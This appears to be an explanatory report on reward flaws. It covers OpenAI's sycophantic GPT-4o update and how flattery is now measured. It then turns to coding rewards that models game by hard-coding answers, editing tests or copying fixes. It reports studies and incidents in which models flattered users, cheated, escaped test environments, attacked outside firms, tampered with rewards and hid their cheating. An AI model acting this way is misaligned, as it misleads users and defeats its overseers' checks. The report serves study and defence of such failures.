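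Concern about tone came close to the real problem but did not quite identify it. In the *Science* study, delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference to the results. According to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that the results depended on what the chatbot told people about their actions. A tester who asked only for less gushing language might have approved an equally harmful version.

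Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. This is compatible with OpenAI's account if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But it means the company had more specific evidence than testers' sense that the model was slightly off.

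OpenAI had to decide whether testers' subjective concerns alone were enough reason to withhold an update that had passed its evaluations and pleased its trial users. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Release and withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery and posted examples. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked if they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. According to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, ChatGPT told them they might be closer to that than they realised.

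More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice. The company admitted that this use had not been a primary focus.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the model's flattery by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

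The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until February 2026. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, so they are poor evidence about the few days when the April update was in use.

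OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch
- to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback
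- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

### How OpenAI and others now measure flattery

The promised tests for sycophancy appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

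If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, some of this improvement could come from the model learning what the grader scores highly. Outside tests suggest that much of it is real. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London played a user whose delusions grew over 116 turns. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that GPT-4o validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 recognised the crisis and refused to write a letter explaining the delusions to the user's family. Digital Trends reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, also found improvement in the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

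Flattery is harder to measure in ordinary advice, where there may be no correct answer to compare with. The *Science* researchers used human judgement as the reference. They took 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked 11 models for their view. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

Another method, which needs no reference answer, is to make opposite claims to the model in separate conversations. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then claimed the opposite in a new conversation. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and replied "Broadly, yes" to the second. One pair of replies proves little, since the second claim may have better support, but the same test on hundreds of questions would show how far a model's answers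 shift towards the user's views.

OpenAI has also asked more experts to define a good answer. Its MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, uses 1,215 synthetic conversations with rubrics written by psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. Some criteria cover reality testing, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing with a delusion. Forty-four adults who had used AI for emotional support also gave their views, but only on the less urgent conversations. One of OpenAI's own models grades the answers.

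A broader test covers the Model Spec as a whole, including personality and tone. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, found that GPT-4o followed the rules in 72 percent of 596 short conversations, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5 Instant and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averages fewer than three conversations for each of its 225 rules, so it is too coarse to track a single fault such as flattery.

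### Whether the promises held

OpenAI has used its new tests when deciding on releases. According to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, the company made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after users complained that it was cold, and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reported results on emotional reliance and mental health but had no section on sycophancy.

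One of those results raised a dilemma like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke safety policy, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the update anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This decision was easier to defend than the earlier one, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and the trials measured bad responses instead of whether users were pleased. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of the total, so a trial could miss an increase that matters.

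The promise to block releases over qualitative concerns is the hardest to check. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a case where it did so, though a company has little reason to announce an update it held back. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that trains models after their initial training. The move may let the team influence a reward earlier, but may also make it harder for them to oppose the group's releases.

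OpenAI also still has commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### Turning unease into a test

OpenAI's decision to release the update may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Testers often dislike a change of style, and a company that blocked every update they felt uneasy about would block many good ones. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 90 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 9 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so three out of four warnings would be false alarms. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates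 that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable their warnings were.

OpenAI could have investigated the testers' concern without abandoning the update. Even if testers raised three false alarms for every real fault, a few days of extra testing would have done little harm compared with releasing a faulty model to 500 million people. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The good results from the user trial were also a poor reason to dismiss the testers, because users would be expected to approve of a flattering model.

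OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what such a follow-up could look like. It describes the company's investigation of a less serious fault, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. The word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers.

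Staff later compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and looked at how each reward signal scored them. A signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets. That personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit had spread to answers written without it. OpenAI removed the signal, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training.

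The same comparison would work for flattery. Testers who felt the April model was off could have written a candid and a flattering answer to each of a few hundred questions, and OpenAI could have computed the full reward for both. In the candle example, the flattering answer would have scored 10.5 and the candid one 10.4. The check needs only the reward signals and their weights, so if someone had already suspected flattery, the company could have run it before training the update.

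## Coding tasks graded by automatic tests

When developers train a language model to code, they give it a programming task, run its code on chosen inputs, and check the results with short programs called tests. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build the larger tasks. They search public software projects for a reported fault and the change that fixed it. The model receives the report and the project from before the fix. After the model edits the code, a grader runs tests that fail on the old version and pass with the original fix. The model doesn't see these tests while it works.

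When a task comes from a software project, the project's own programmers typically wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to decide what reward any attempt at the problem should get. Other tasks come from programming contests, engineers at AI companies or language models.

### A leap-year function with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The tests use 2000 and 2024, which are leap years, and 2023, which isn't. All four programs below pass, so each earns a reward of 1. The last two columns show what would happen if the grader also tested 2028 and 1900.

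| Program | Original three tests | 2028 (leap year) | 1900 (not a leap year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes for 2000 and 2024 only | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Answers yes if the year is divisible by 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Applies the full calendar rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stops before the first test and reports success | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The program in the top row copies the expected answers and is wrong about any leap year the tests don't include. Testing only whether the year is divisible by 4 is an honest mistake, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For example, 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. The program in the bottom row does no work, but it passes if the grader checks only that the run finished without an error.

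On a task this small, a model would probably write the correct program anyway. But on a hard problem, it can be much easier to write a program that lists the expected answers than one that computes them, and training reinforces whatever passes the tests. Someone who knows the calendar could improve these tests by suggesting 1900 as a test case, even if they can't program.

A test can also be wrong. Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, so a test writer who took the expected answers from Excel would list 1900 as a leap year. A correct program would then fail the test, while one that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 would pass.

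*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied cheating using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass only by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program with a success signal before any check ran. The researchers put hints about both tricks in the model's instructions, and built a comparison version in which neither trick worked.

### Tests and answers within the model's reach

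A coding model can often edit any file in the project's folders. If those files include the tests, it can pass by changing or deleting them. The usual remedy is to restore the original test files before grading, as *Maco-RL* (2026) does.

The researchers also had to deal with models that found the answer in the project files. To build a task, developers usually copy a whole project and reset it to the moment before the fix. If they leave the later history on the disk, the model can look up the fix. On one task from Django, a popular tool for building websites, the model looked up the fix and made the same change. On others, it copied the missing code from a leftover build folder or a duplicate of the source. The researchers removed these copies and the parts of the history that exposed fixes.

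More tests wouldn't have caught the copying, because the copied fix is correct. The harm is that the model learns to search for an answer key instead of working the problem out. Someone has to look at how the model reached its answer, as well as at the code, to notice the copying.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

Some tasks are impossible as stated, because the tests contradict the request or because the task depends on something missing, such as a server that is offline. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a task. Seven are honest and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. Since training favours attempts that score above the average, it reinforces only the one that cheated.

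Researchers also use impossible tasks to measure cheating. A benchmark called ImpossibleBench changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the request. A model can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used these tasks to test whether character training, which aims to give a model good values, would keep it from learning to cheat. The researchers gave a small OpenAI model this training and then trained it on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model still learned to cheat.

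### How many tasks are faulty

Published fault rates range from about a tenth to more than half, partly because researchers count different faults. The highest is for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that OpenAI retired it after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems it examined. The rate could be lower among the problems OpenAI didn't examine.

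The best figure for faults in training tasks comes from Anthropic, which froze its training environments (each one a task with its files and grader) for about a month in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including broken tasks, wrong settings and openings for cheating. These environments were already in use, and the company had been screening for such faults for several model generations. It admits that its screening still misses some flawed environments.

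Tasks written by language models have faults too. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used model-generated scenarios, some meant to let a model cheat and others meant to make cheating impossible. When people checked them, 88 percent of the scenarios meant to allow cheating reliably worked as intended, but only 64 percent of those meant to prevent it did. Tasks without loopholes are apparently harder to write than tasks with them.

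A fault in the scoring system can affect every task at once. The Berkeley researchers described in Buntz's article built a program that exploited the scoring systems of eight benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, it scored 100 percent on six benchmarks, about 98 percent on another and 73 percent on the last.

### Training a model on flawed environments

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when a model trains on many such tasks. They trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of these during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating. The researchers then put the model into simulated situations, some based on recent security incidents. Another language model produced the result of every action, so the model's actions did not affect real systems.

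The trained model tried hard to get high scores, even by doing harm. It broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree.

The bad behaviour had limits. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model was no worse than an ordinary Claude model at tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when somebody urged it to. It would do such things when it learned from the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. In one of Anthropic's examples, it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. OpenAI calls this pattern reward-seeking, meaning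 that a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, found that bad behaviour spread more widely. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it on real coding environments. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other bad behaviour appeared exactly when the model learned to cheat. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and sabotaged research, including the study's own code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

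The two studies started with different models, which may explain much of the difference. The 2025 model had only learned to predict text, so cheating was among the first things it learned about how to behave. The 2026 model was a version of Claude, and some of its earlier training probably still shaped its behavior outside graded tasks. Anthropic's report that adding alignment training can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking fits this explanation. But the studies also used different environments and tests, so we can't determine the cause by comparing them.

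How a model understands its cheating also seems to affect whether it misbehaves more widely. In the 2025 study, when the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same protection by first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but this didn't work.

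The 2026 model behaved badly mainly when it saw a grader. This is only partly reassuring, because coding models routinely run tests and have their code reviewed, so ordinary work can look much like grading. A model may also learn to act as if there is a grader when there isn't one. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

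### Cheating in finished models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had been looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. By that account, they pursued a high score at the expense of a company that had no part in the test.

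The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent.

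Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a test of free space would not detect.

The exact rates are uncertain and depend on the scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate of any model, and the next lowest was 39 percent.

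In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent gets 50 chances a day, each as tempting as a Gray Swan scenario and independent of the others, then at a rate of 0.8 percent the probability that it cheats at least once that day is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33 percent. At 4.1 percent, the probability is about 88 percent.

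### Reviewing tasks and hiding tests

Before training, a reviewer can check that the tests cover the request, that the model can't access them and that a correct solution passes. Anthropic has language models screen every environment and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than reviewers could vet them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company has since tightened the rules for dismissing a warning.

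A domain expert could help most with the content of the tests. An engineer can check whether the model can delete a test file, but may not know that the test years should include 1900, or which unusual cases matter in a payroll or dosing program.

Hidden tests make copying harder, because a model can't hard-code answers it hasn't seen. In the leap-year example, testing 2028 would expose the program that copied the answers. But in the experiments in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), hidden tests added only a little to what a language model could detect by judging the work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases. A program that answers yes for exactly two years would look suspicious to almost any reader, regardless of its test results.

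Unusually high scores can also be a sign of cheating. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, inspected unusually high-scoring runs by hand. Where they found cheating, they read every run on the same tasks and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Checking high scores therefore catches only successful cheating. It doesn't work when tests simply pass or fail, since an honest pass and a dishonest one both score 1. On those tasks METR had another model read the runs, but both the score checks and the model raised many false alarms.

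Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for other checks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

### Searching a draft for loopholes

A program can do some of the searching for loopholes that people do in the check on driving rewards. The designer gives an optimiser the draft rules, rewards it for a high score and reads what it produces.

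Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes in regulations, which resemble reward functions because they set measurable conditions but only partly state their purpose. Of the 72 simulated settings, 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed or tried to close. The researchers removed these fixes to see whether the model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 settings were synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes to fictional worlds.

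The model read the rules and how outcomes would be scored. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. It wrote a batch of plans in plain language, and a second model worked out which actions each plan involved and what score they would produce. The reward was

- 0 if the plan was unusable or broke a rule added earlier
- 0.5 plus its rank within the batch, from 0 to 1, if it was valid but didn't beat the best score so far
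- 1 plus its rank if it did

After each round, the program wrote a new rule to close any loophole that had worked, and the model had to look for another. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes the model found with this training and with three methods that left its weights unchanged.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans in a single batch | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
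| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

During training, the model found about 61 percent of the known loopholes in the historical settings, and about 91 percent of the strategies it produced there matched a known one. In the 40 invented settings, it found only about 52 percent. Liu and colleagues think training works better on realistic rules because those rules contain several interacting weaknesses. Another possibility is that the model had read about the historical loopholes, which were all public. Either explanation could account for its results on drug patents, where it found loopholes in roughly the order that US authorities had dealt with them, then found some that pending bills would close.

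The method in the top row, asking a model for a large batch of plans, may be the most useful for practitioners. It found more than half of the historical loopholes and did better than training in the fictional settings. It needs no training, so a team could try it on a draft reward in an afternoon. The wording of the request matters, because models often refused when asked directly for loopholes but almost never when asked to maximise a score.

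One setting gave a traveller a point for every dollar saved on air fares and 50 points for arriving. The model's plan included hidden-city ticketing, or buying a cheaper ticket that connects through the real destination and skipping the last flight. The plan also called for taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and leaving frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. It matched nine of the ten known fixes, though a plan that lists many tactics can match many fixes without working any of them out in detail. A language model did the matching, and in a check it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases.

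When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the historical settings by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. New rules often failed too, because they banned the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism. In longer runs, the model kept using the same exploit and described it in terms that complied with the new rule. Designers who patch a reward each time they find a loophole could have the same problem.

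The search also needs a way to score each plan. The researchers had to write out the possible actions and their effects for every setting, and a loophole that depends on an action they left out can't earn a reward. Scoring is easier for coding tasks because the grader already exists and anyone can run it.

Liu and colleagues say that domain experts must check any loophole the search proposes before anyone acts on it. In the historical settings, about 13 percent of the distinct strategies it found matched no known fix, and these could be new loopholes or plans that wouldn't work. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a loophole, since an airline considers hidden-city ticketing a breach of contract and many travellers consider it a sensible way to save money.
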